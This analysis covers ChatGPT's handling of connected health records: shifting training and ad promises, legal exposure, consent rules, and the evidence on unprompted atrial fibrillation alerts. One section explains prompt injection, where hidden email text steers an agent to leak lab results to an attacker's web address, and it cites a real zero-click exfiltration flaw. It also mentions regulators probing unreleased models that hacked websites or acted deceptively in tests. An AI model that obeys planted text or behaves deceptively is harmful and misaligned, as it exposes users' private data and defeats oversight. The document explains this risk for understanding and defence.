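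The most important change is in the first row. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever training setting a user had chosen. The promise was still on its help page at the start of November. In its November 19 notice, OpenAI keeps the promise for the synced data but says it may use conversations that refer to those data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

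According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out. So if the 52-year-old asks what the blood test means and has never opened the data settings, OpenAI may use the conversation for training. The original lab entry would stay out of the training data, but ChatGPT's reply would probably repeat the number and explain what it could mean. A company can also delete a chat much more easily than it can remove the chat's influence on a model.

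The wording on advertising has also narrowed. In July, the promise covered both connected data and conversations that used them, while the November notice mentions only synced data. OpenAI does not say that it uses those conversations to target ads, but a regulator would find it harder to show that such targeting broke the November notice than the July promise.

In January, OpenAI promised that health information would never flow back into chats outside the Health space. The July version dropped that limit, though early users' old health chats stay in a separate project with its original limits. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used health data. Since September, however, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins (the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services), which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it.

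The FTC could enforce any of these promises for as long as it applied. OpenAI can change them for the future, and its notice says that it may, but not that it will, tell users about important changes by email or another notification. It is less clear whether OpenAI can apply new terms to data it has already collected. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, because it had changed its privacy policy and then rented out data it had collected under a promise not to do so.

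By the same reasoning, OpenAI would take a legal risk if it trained on conversations from August without asking the users first, because it was promising at the time not to train on them. The November notice does not specify whether the change covers earlier conversations.

The promises on encryption and deletion are more stable, but both are narrower than they may sound. OpenAI encrypts all chats in storage and in transit, and gives connected health data extra encryption. This protects the data from someone who intercepts the traffic or steals a disk, but OpenAI's own systems can still read it, as they must to answer a question. The FTC can act on false claims about encryption, as it did against the video-call company Zoom in 2020.

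When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the data synced from it within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has written about that data stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation. If the 52-year-old disconnected the clinic but kept the chat, the prediabetes result would still be in the chat. Conversations can also create memories, which ChatGPT uses to personalize later chats, so the user may have to delete those too.

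### Courts, police and company sales

A court can order a company to keep records it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order applied to consumer chats, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, most of them written by people who had nothing to do with the case.

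HIPAA allows a clinic to hand over records under a court order, and sometimes in response to a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) that no judge has signed. Without a judge's signature, the clinic normally needs assurance that whoever requested the records has tried to notify the patient or has asked the court to limit how the records are used. HIPAA places no equivalent duty on a consumer chatbot company. An older federal law restricts what online services can reveal to private litigants about people's communications, but it is unclear whether it covers a conversation with a chatbot.

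In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side may not need to get a user's chats from OpenAI. If the 52-year-old sued over an injury, the defendant's lawyers could ask the plaintiff to produce relevant chats, just as they might ask for emails.

OpenAI says in the notice that it may disclose data to the police when it believes in good faith that the law requires it. It also reserves the right to disclose data to prevent illegal activity, to protect people's safety, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms or the law. In January, Crawford asked how OpenAI would handle police requests and whether it would tell the user, but OpenAI answers neither question in the notice. He was particularly concerned about chats on reproductive health, which might interest prosecutors in some states.

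OpenAI may also disclose personal data "in connection with a business transaction", such as a sale of the company. The Record compares this risk to the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company whose customers learned that their data were for sale to the highest bidder. In March 2025, Ferguson wrote to the federal officials overseeing the bankruptcy and argued that any buyer should have to honor 23andMe's privacy promises. Privacy promises can still apply after a company is sold, but someone has to enforce them.

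### Insurers and employers

Neither insurers nor employers have a special right to demand data from a chatbot company. The Affordable Care Act also bars health insurers that sell plans to individuals from refusing to cover the 52-year-old or charging them more because of prediabetes. Disability law limits what employers can ask about workers' health.

Life and disability insurers have more freedom, since they can usually take health into account when they set prices, and they often ask applicants for permission to see their medical records. The clinic's records would already include the blood test, so an insurer would learn little from ChatGPT's copy, but it could learn a lot from the conversation about it. Someone might tell a chatbot about chest pain that they never mentioned to a doctor, then leave it off an application for life insurance. If the insurer later disputed a claim, the chat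 could become evidence that the application was false.

### When malicious text makes an agent leak data

An assistant that can read private data and send messages creates a newer risk. Language models receive the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and they can mistake part of a document for an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in an email or on a web page, a technique called prompt injection.

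Suppose the 52-year-old asks ChatGPT to go through their email and list upcoming appointments. One message is from an attacker and contains instructions in white text on a white background to find the latest lab results and include them in a web address that the attacker controls. If the model opens that address, the attacker receives the prediabetes result, while the 52-year-old sees only a list of appointments.

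Such attacks have worked on real products. In September 2025, the security company Radware described how a single email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send personal data from a connected inbox to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then.

Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, extra safeguards from OpenAI check whether the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI's red-team exercises, in which testers try to break the safeguards, also cover this risk. Its descriptions of these tests do not include failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often an attack would succeed.

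The risk grows with the number of apps a user connects. An assistant that can read only lab results cannot receive a malicious email, and one that cannot send anything cannot easily leak data. Agents such as dots therefore give an attacker more ways to attack and leave the user fewer chances to notice.

If an attacker obtained the blood test this way, the FTC's rule would probably treat it as a breach, because the 52-year-old had not authorized the disclosure. The company would have to notify the 52-year-old once it discovered the leak, but its monitoring systems might log the leak as an ordinary web page visit by the agent.

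### Federal efforts to move more records into apps

The US government is making it easier for patients to move records into apps. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, hospitals and makers of medical record software can face penalties if they unreasonably block the sharing of electronic records. Federal certification rules also require much of that software to let patients' apps connect using the FHIR format.

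The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has also pushed for this. In July 2025, it announced that more than 60 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Google and Amazon, had voluntarily pledged to help build a system in which patients can get their records from different providers and use them in apps. CMS wanted to encourage conversational AI assistants, among other uses. TEFCA is meant to serve the same goal by letting a patient's app find records across several networks with one request.

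These policies solve the problem of scattered records. A patient with three doctors may have three portals, and none of the doctors may see the full record. But each connection to a consumer app creates another copy of the record outside HIPAA, and an app's weak privacy terms generally do not give the clinic grounds to refuse to send it. CMS can ask for good conduct from the companies that signed its voluntary pledges, but those pledges do not give patients the rights they have under HIPAA.

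### The bill to protect health data outside HIPAA

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. On July 30, 2026, the committee approved a heavily rewritten version by 22 votes to 0, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

The bill would protect health information based on what it reveals, regardless of who holds it. Legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu explains in the Petrie-Flom Center article that people could see the data a company holds about them, correct it, move it to another service, and have it deleted within 30 days. Companies would need written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing. HIPAA would still govern clinics and hospitals.

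The bill would bar companies from collecting or keeping more health information than they reasonably need, with some exceptions. It would also require HHS to write binding rules on how much health information companies may use to train and run AI models, and to review those rules at least every three years. OpenAI's November change on training would then be subject to those rules as well as to the company's own notice.

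Alston & Bird also describes the bill's stricter standard for removing identifying details from data. HIPAA currently lets organizations do this by deleting a fixed list of items, such as names and dates. Under the bill, that alone would no longer be enough. The change matters for chat logs because a long conversation about an unusual combination of illnesses can identify someone even without a name.

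The bill would bar companies from giving health data to government agencies without a warrant, subpoena, court order or similar legal demand. This would prevent informal handovers and sales to agencies. It would not keep the 52-year-old's chats out of a lawsuit, and an agency could still get them with a subpoena.

Only HHS and the FTC would enforce the bill, so people could not sue under it. Stronger state laws would remain in force, so Washington residents would keep their right to sue under their state's law.

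Much of the bill's effect would depend on rules that HHS has not written. HHS would have 18 months after the bill became law to write them, so they would not be due until mid-2028 even if the president signed it this month. Liu expects the rules to be narrow because agencies that fear lawsuits stay close to what a statute says. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down a 2024 HHS rule that gave reproductive health records extra protection. Liu also worries that cautious rules would protect a step count and a fertility log equally, although the log reveals far more. That could either burden harmless fitness apps or leave the most sensitive data with too little protection.

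No senator on the committee spoke against the bill, but Alston & Bird thinks it may struggle to get time on the Senate floor and could meet resistance from health app developers and advertising companies. It must also pass both houses before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or it will have to be reintroduced.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed them and that the inquiry began in the summer. The FTC declined to say more, so most of the details come from one unnamed source quoted in Curi's *Scoop* (2026).

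According to that source, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI told the press it would "engage constructively" with the agency.

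The immediate cause of the FTC's investigation was a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. None of the published details mention medical records. But the FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which also covers promises about health data, and it has asked for OpenAI's privacy policies. OpenAI rewrote its health notice five weeks after receiving the subpoena. If the FTC compares versions of the company's policies, the change in what they say about training would be an obvious thing to ask about.

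On the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi does not mention health records in connection with that case either, but the lawsuit shows that states are willing to use general consumer law against a chatbot company without waiting for Congress.

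## What does a user consent to when connecting health data?

When the 52-year-old signs in to the clinic's portal through ChatGPT, they may think they are only agreeing to let ChatGPT see their records. But the connection can allow OpenAI to fetch the records, store them, use them in chats on any subject, draw new conclusions from them, pass them to other apps and act on them. Someone who wants help with a blood test may not want the software to search the same data for signs of heart disease.

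### What the screens ask

The table shows how a new user in the United States gives each permission under ChatGPT's current default settings.

| What ChatGPT can do | How the user allows it | How the user can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch clinic records and watch data | Signs in to the portal and picks categories of watch data | Disconnect the source |
| Store the data | No further step | Disconnect the source |
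| Use the data in any chat | No further step | Choose "Always ask" |
| Draw new conclusions, including unprompted ones | No further step | No separate switch on the help page |
| Pass data to another app | Requests a task that involves the app; ChatGPT may ask for confirmation | Choose "Always ask" or disconnect the other app |
| Act on the data | Requests the action; ChatGPT may ask for confirmation | Choose "Always ask" |

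Users have finer control over sharing watch data than medical records. They can share heart rate and withhold sleep data, but OpenAI describes no similar way to share a blood test and withhold a psychiatrist's notes. Its help page from before July advised people to connect records only if they were comfortable with everything in them being in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines four settings. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading anything from a connected account. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it must still ask before making changes. The default, "Allow low-risk actions", also lets it take actions it judges to be low-risk without asking. "Allow all actions" removes the remaining prompts for supported actions and carries a warning.

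"Low-risk" refers to an action's possible effects, not to how private the data are. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email and sharing sensitive health information. By default, ChatGPT can read a medical record to suggest a restaurant without asking for approval, because nothing leaves ChatGPT. But if the 52-year-old asks for lunch ideas while a colleague is looking at the screen, a reply that mentions the user's blood pressure discloses it to the colleague.

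### How the defaults changed during 2026

The January version kept these uses further apart by confining health data to a separate space, although ChatGPT could still use context from ordinary chats there. Other companies' apps were off by default, and users had to give an app separate permission to work inside Health even if they had already connected it to ChatGPT.

In July, OpenAI removed the separation between its health space and other chats because testers had mostly talked about health outside that space, and moving there "added an unnecessary step". The testers' behavior is good evidence that people don't sort their questions into medical and ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence that they wanted ChatGPT to use their records in every chat, because where they talked about health doesn't show which data they wanted it to use.

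The July version added a prompt that let users approve use of the data once or always. Since September, new connections have followed the general plugin setting instead, so a choice someone made months ago for a calendar app can determine how ChatGPT handles their medical records.

OpenAI justified the September change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Some of them surely found this useful, and others may have been tired of the prompts. Up to 30% had not made that choice, and new users who would rather be asked now have to find the setting themselves.

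### What disconnecting and deleting remove

A user withdraws consent by removing the source in the Accounts tab, which deletes the synced data but not the chats or memories based on it. Users can easily confuse this with other controls. Switching to "Always ask" does not disconnect anything. According to OpenAI's earlier help page, deleting a chat left the connected records in place. Locking a chat, an option since October, hides it from the chat history but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI can use it for training.

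A temporary chat creates no memories and by default cannot use plugins. If the 52-year-old opens one to ask privately about the pulse readings, ChatGPT won't have the readings unless they turn on personalization at the start.

Disconnecting also doesn't retrieve data that has already been shared. If ChatGPT emailed a training plan to a running partner, the partner still has it. Text messages from a dot go through Linq, a messaging company, so a text about the user's heart rate would involve one more company.

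Training is the hardest use to reverse. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) points out that turning off "Improve the model for everyone" does not affect data OpenAI has already used. It also describes a September forum thread in which users reported that the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. These reports are anecdotal, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. But since November the same setting has governed conversations that mention connected health data, so a fault in it would now matter more.

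### Consent and withdrawal under the GDPR

ChatGPT's record connections aren't available in Europe, but the GDPR is a useful standard for judging them. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. Article 9 bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer chatbot the obvious exception is explicit consent for one or more stated purposes. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented, and must keep the request separate from other terms and write it in plain language. It must also make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

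One consent button could probably cover both fetching and storing records to answer the user's questions, since neither is much use without the other. Training a model is a different purpose and would need its own request. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A training setting that is on by default has the same defect. A company can sometimes process ordinary data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests", but this does not lift the ban on processing health data.

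The September default is more debatable. OpenAI could argue that a person who connects their records to a chatbot plainly wants it to use them. That is convincing for health questions, but OpenAI would need to have told users clearly, before they connected their records, that it would also use them for restaurant suggestions.

ChatGPT would do well on ease of withdrawal for the synced data, because removing an account takes a few taps. It would do worse on copies in chats, which the user has to find and delete separately. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the company normally has to erase data it no longer has a legal ground to keep.

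### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where such a decision uses health data, the company generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards. If the decision rests on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

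Advice is usually not a decision in this sense. The 52-year-old can still call a doctor if ChatGPT's answer is that their pulse looks harmless. But the software's output can be a decision if someone else acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a health assistant's urgency score could be a decision if a clinic used it to choose who got an appointment this week.

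It is harder to tell whether an agent's actions count as significant automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Booking an ECG has little lasting effect, but canceling a cardiology appointment because the readings have improved might have a large one. The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 law but kept tight limits on significant automated decisions that use health data.

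### When a guess about someone's health is health data

The GDPR's definition of health data covers anything that reveals a person's health status, and the Court of Justice has read the protected categories broadly. In 2022, it ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could infer it. In 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*, it held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else.

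A 2023 ruling against Meta matters most for risk notifications. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A notification of "possible atrial fibrillation" would therefore be health data about the 52-year-old even if their heart is healthy. Many warnings from wearables are wrong, so a company would be creating a lot of false health data and would need a legal ground for all of it.

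The objection to these rulings is that they leave very little outside the category. The Court's adviser in *Lindenapotheke*, Advocate General Szpunar, thought the link between an order and the customer's health was too loose. If an order for painkillers counts, asking for low-salt recipes might too, and companies could ask for explicit consent so often that users stop reading the requests.

The rulings change little for someone who has connected medical records, because those records are already health data. They matter more for an agent that can read a person's email and calendar. Such an agent could infer from repeated hospital appointments that the person is having chemotherapy, even though they never connected a medical record and so never saw a health consent screen.

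### Consent in Washington state

Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closest to this standard in the United States. A company must get opt-in consent for a specified purpose before collecting health data, unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the person requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through deceptive design. Consent to share data must be separate from consent to collect them.

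The act covers inferred conditions and defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving. Searching the 52-year-old's pulse readings for atrial fibrillation therefore counts as collecting new health data. The search is probably necessary for what they requested if they asked about their pulse, but the company would have a weaker case for that if they connected the watch to plan their workouts.

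Of OpenAI's current settings, the one for training looks hardest to defend under the act. OpenAI can answer a question about a blood test without later training on the conversation, so the exception for necessary data is hard to apply. A user who leaves a switch in its default position also does not appear to have opted in. OpenAI could argue that improving the model is part of the service, or that it removes identifying details first, since the act does not cover properly de-identified data. Courts have had little chance to settle such arguments because the first private lawsuit under the act, against Amazon, was filed only in February 2025.

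### Do people understand what they agree to?

In the most relevant recent study, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues at Duke University (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that laws such as HIPAA protected what they typed, as they would a conversation with a licensed therapist. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but the mistake directly affects the decision to connect records.

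Larger studies are older and concern other products. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for a made-up social network. Given a quick way to join, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of participants did not mention this when asked for concerns. The students had little at stake, so people connecting their own medical records may read more carefully.

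Short permission screens did not inform users much better. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed users before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and only 3% of 308 people surveyed answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Phones now show a request when an app first needs the data, much like ChatGPT's July prompt. Longer documents still seem to go mostly unread. In Pew Research Center's 2023 survey of 5,101 American adults, 56% said they frequently click "agree" without reading the privacy policy.

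These studies suggest that most users probably couldn't list the six permissions after connecting, or explain what "low-risk actions" include, although none of the studies tested a health assistant's screens. A regulator can check whether a company wrote its request clearly, but a clear request is legally valid even if the user taps through it in two seconds.

### Relatives, partners and teenagers

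During setup, ChatGPT invites users to add their family history. If the 52-year-old enters that their mother had a stroke at 60, the entry helps the assistant judge the user's own risk, but it is also the mother's health information. OpenAI says in its privacy notice that it collects information about users' families. The mother is not asked for consent and may never learn that the entry exists.

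The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the 52-year-old would not breach it by typing in the mother's health data. That exemption doesn't cover the company. If the mother is alive and identifiable, the company needs its own legal ground for processing her data, and her child cannot give explicit consent for her. Washington's act has a similar gap, because its exception for necessary data applies only when the person the data describe has requested the service, and the mother has not.

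Enforcing these rules strictly would be a mistake. Doctors have long recorded family histories without contacting the relatives, and an assistant that couldn't take the mother's stroke into account would give worse advice. A sensible compromise would let the company use the entry to answer the user's questions but not to train models or build a profile of the mother.

A user's records can also include information about a partner, such as in notes about infertility, a sexually transmitted infection or violence at home. OpenAI says the connected feature is for the user's own records. For anyone who needs to view someone else's information, it suggests a separate account, or a project with its own memory and uploaded files. This helps someone who cares for a sick spouse, but OpenAI's instructions don't include a step to confirm that the spouse has agreed.

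OpenAI launched the July version for adults only. Its guidance on parental controls now describes Health as on by default for eligible teenagers, though a teenager would still have to connect any records. A parent with a linked account can turn the feature off, which disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data but leaves the teenager's chats. The parent's restriction ends if the accounts are later unlinked.

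Parental control is an imperfect substitute for a teenager's own consent. In many US states, minors can get some care confidentially, such as contraception or addiction treatment, and they may have reasons to keep it from a parent. Under the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service alone from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit, such as the United Kingdom.

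### Alternatives to agreeing once

With "Always ask", ChatGPT already lets users give permission for each use of their data. This ties consent to a purpose, because the user knows what they have just asked when the permission prompt appears. But the prompts interrupt the user, and people who see the same one every day tend to approve it automatically. Per-use permission also works poorly for unprompted messages, since an agent that checks the user's pulse overnight can't wait for approval each time. A user could instead approve a task, such as a nightly check for irregular heartbeats over the next three months, though this wouldn't settle whether they had also agreed to receive bad news.

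Time limits would end connections that users have forgotten about. Under Washington law, a signed authorization to sell health data already expires after a year. Some clinic connections to ChatGPT also expire, and the user has to reconnect. But if the assistant stopped receiving the 52-year-old's readings in March, they might hear nothing in April and assume that their heart was fine. The company would need to tell them clearly that it had stopped checking.

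Another option is to delay the request for consent. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in 2025 that would have made companies wait at least 24 hours after someone opened an account before asking to use their data for anything beyond the service itself. The governor vetoed it that December. A delay gives people time to think, though they may be no more likely to read the request the next day.

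Processing data on the user's hardware avoids much of the problem, because the company never receives the records. HiMe, an open-source system by Liu and colleagues, works this way. Its two best local models answered 91% of questions about wearable data correctly, slightly fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers. The smallest local model answered none correctly.

The two better local models need powerful hardware. On a data center chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, one took 21 seconds to complete a five-message conversation and the other took 97. An ordinary laptop would be much slower, if it could run them at all. The user also becomes responsible for updates and security. Privacy depends on how they set up the system, since HiMe can send its replies through messaging services such as Telegram and WeChat, which takes the results outside the home again.

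A legal duty of loyalty would rely much less on the user's choices. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies entrusted with people's personal data should have to act in those people's interests, somewhat as doctors and lawyers do. A company could then not defend a harmful use of health data just by showing that the user had ticked a box. OpenAI, for example, would have to show that training by default on conversations about medical records did not put its own interests ahead of its users'.

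Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a duty of loyalty to users could conflict with directors' duty to shareholders, especially where a company earns money from users' data. The conflict is real but not unusual, since private hospitals also have owners and still can't treat patients however they like. The more practical problem is that the duty is vague. Loyalty could mean using the 52-year-old's data to improve a model that may later help them, or leaving the data alone, and companies might wait years for a court to decide which.

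## Should an assistant warn people of risks they did not ask about?

A company that owed its users loyalty would still have to decide what to do when its software detected a possible risk they hadn't asked about. Suppose the 52-year-old connected the watch to plan workouts, and a nightly check finds several weeks of irregular pulse readings. The assistant could warn the user or mention the readings only if asked.

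### The case for warning

Atrial fibrillation often has no symptoms, so the 52-year-old may never have a reason to ask about it. *Is machine learning the future for atrial fibrillation screening?*, a 2022 review, reports that the condition carries five times the usual risk of stroke and that anticoagulants (blood thinners) can reduce that risk by up to two-thirds.

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results of EQUAL, a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to ordinary care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the ordinary-care group. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, 57.1% of the cases in the watch group had no symptoms, while every case in the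 ordinary-care group had symptoms. An assistant that waited for a question about symptoms would have had nothing to respond to in the symptomless cases.

Warnings might also reach people who rarely see a doctor. The 2022 review notes that British and European guidance relied on opportunistic checks, in which a doctor feels the pulse of a patient who has come in for another reason. These checks miss people who don't visit a doctor. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening may most benefit people aged 65 to 74, partly because they may see doctors less often than older people do.

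This argument is stronger for a watch than for a health assistant. People can connect clinic records only if they have been to a clinic, so the users an assistant has the most data about have already seen a doctor. Wearables also reach some groups much more than others. Heartline, a large American trial of the Apple Watch, recruited iPhone owners aged 65 or over. *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of those who gave their details were White.

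### What a warning can cost

Correct warnings can harm people, as false ones do, because they can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the person. Better sensors don't solve this problem and can make it worse, because they pick up milder cases.

In the LOOP trial in Denmark, Svendsen and colleagues (2021) recruited 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one risk factor for stroke, and offered a quarter of them a small heart monitor implanted under the skin. Over about five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of the monitored group and 12.2% of the others. So about 60% of the diagnoses in the monitored group would probably not have happened in that time under ordinary care. Some of those people may have benefited from treatment, but many had only short episodes. Only 6% of the monitored group had an episode longer than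 24 hours, according to *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*.

The monitors also detected slow heart rhythms, which were not the trial's focus. *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports about six times as many diagnoses of slow rhythms in the monitored group, and more pacemakers, but no clear reduction in fainting or sudden death. An assistant that reads lab results, prescriptions and sleep data could produce many more such incidental findings.

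Warnings can also frighten people. Rosman and colleagues (2024) studied 172 American patients who already had atrial fibrillation, about half of whom used a wearable. The wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and contacted their clinics informally more often, and one in five reported intense fear and anxiety in response to irregular rhythm notifications. Worried patients may be more likely to buy a wearable, so the study can't show that the devices caused the worry. In an extreme case that Rosman and colleagues described in 2020, a 70-year-old woman recorded 916 ECGs in a year and made 12 visits to clinics and emergency departments.

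Many warnings lead to a medical visit. In the Apple Heart Study, 57% of the notified participants who answered a survey after 90 days had contacted a health care provider outside the study. The rest had not, so a notification can also achieve nothing. Wyatt and colleagues (2020) searched Mayo Clinic records and found 264 patients who had come in about an abnormal pulse detected with an Apple Watch. Of these, 30 (11.4%) received a heart diagnosis that called for action. The study covered one health system in the feature's first months, but it suggests that most such visits ended without an important finding.

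EQUAL's results are more encouraging. In the watch group, 5.9% of patients went to an emergency department, compared with 8.3% of the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But nurses checked the watch group's recordings, a service ordinary watch owners don't have. Johnson and colleagues cite an estimate that half a billion smartwatches have optical pulse sensors, so even rare notifications could create a lot of work for clinics.

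### Does finding atrial fibrillation early prevent strokes?

EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on EQUAL, argues that early detection isn't overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. That is true, but the trials have struggled to show that earlier treatment does this for cases found by screening.

In LOOP, 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the others had a stroke or a clot blocking another artery. This difference could be chance, since the result is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in risk to a 5% increase. Major bleeding, the main danger of anticoagulants, affected 4.3% of the monitored group and 3.5% of the others, which could also be chance. For every 1,000 people monitored, there were about 196 extra diagnoses, perhaps 11 fewer strokes or clots, and perhaps 8 more major bleeds.

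One likely reason for the disappointing result is that atrial fibrillation causes only some strokes. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that strokes from clots formed in the heart were relatively rare among LOOP's participants, and that monitoring did not significantly reduce disabling or fatal strokes. Most of the episodes were also brief, but *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* notes that LOOP was not designed to compare people with different amounts of atrial fibrillation, so the trial doesn't show that anticoagulants are ineffective for everyone with short episodes.

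The Swedish trial STROKESTOP had a slightly better result. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) describes how the trial randomized 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 and invited nearly half of them to record a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Only 51% of those invited took part. After about seven years, the invited group had a 4% lower rate of strokes, clots, serious bleeding and deaths combined, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers also offered anticoagulants to people with known but untreated atrial fibrillation, so the benefit may not have come only from new diagnoses.

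Two later trials used ECG patches for 14 days. GUARD-AF, an American trial, found 52% more atrial fibrillation but no reduction in hospital stays for stroke (Medical Xpress' *Wearable heart monitor enhances diagnosis of irregular heart rhythm, study finds* (2024)). The pandemic stopped recruitment at 11,905 people, far fewer than planned, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit. In Britain, researchers mailed patches to half of 5,040 older patients and saw only modest increases in long-term diagnoses and anticoagulant use (American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025)). The European Society of Cardiology concluded in its summary of GUARD-AF that no trial had yet established that this screening lowers stroke rates.

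Treating brief episodes of atrial fibrillation with an anticoagulant involves a close trade-off. In the ARTESiA trial, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave either the anticoagulant apixaban or aspirin to 4,012 people, with an average age of 77, whose pacemakers or similar devices had recorded such episodes. The yearly rate of stroke or clots was 0.78% with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin, while the yearly rate of major bleeding was 1.71% with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. Giving 1,000 such people apixaban instead of aspirin for a year would therefore prevent about 5 strokes or clots and cause about 8 major bleeds. Many patients would accept this, since a disabling stroke is usually worse than a treatable bleed, but they should decide with a doctor.

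The Heartline trial should provide the most direct evidence on watches. It enrolled 34,244 people and assigned three times as many to the watch group as to the group without it. TCTMD reported that the researchers would present the results at a cardiology conference in late March 2026. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* (Beermann and Duncker, 2026), a review from November, still listed wearables' effect on stroke as a question for future research. Heartline's app also reminded participants to see a doctor after a notification and rewarded them with points, according to *The Heartline Experience*, so a product that only sends the notification might do less.

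These trials enrolled few, if any, people as young as 52. In January 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded that there was insufficient evidence to judge screening for atrial fibrillation in people aged 50 or over without symptoms, so it recommended neither for nor against it. Michiel Winter, EQUAL's senior investigator, told TCTMD that European guidelines recommend screening from the age of 75, or from 65 with another risk factor. Screening for high blood pressure is much less controversial, and the Task Force recommends it for every adult.

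### How the warning does against the classic screening criteria

In 1968, Wilson and Jungner wrote ten criteria for the World Health Organization on when to look for disease in people who feel well. They had in mind health services that invite people for a test. A company that checks a user's pulse every night may not call it screening, but it is doing much the same thing.

| Criterion | A nightly check for atrial fibrillation in the 52-year-old |
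|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Yes |
| An accepted treatment exists | Yes, but its benefit at this person's level of risk is less clear |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Depends on how soon they can get an ECG |
| The disease has a recognizable early stage | Yes, episodes without symptoms |
| A suitable test exists | Doubtful for a pulse reading alone, better with an ECG |
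| People find the test acceptable | Wearing a watch, yes; unrequested checks, unclear |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | Only partly for short episodes |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Not for short episodes |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other care | Unknown |
| The search is continuous | Yes, though repeated checks add false warnings |

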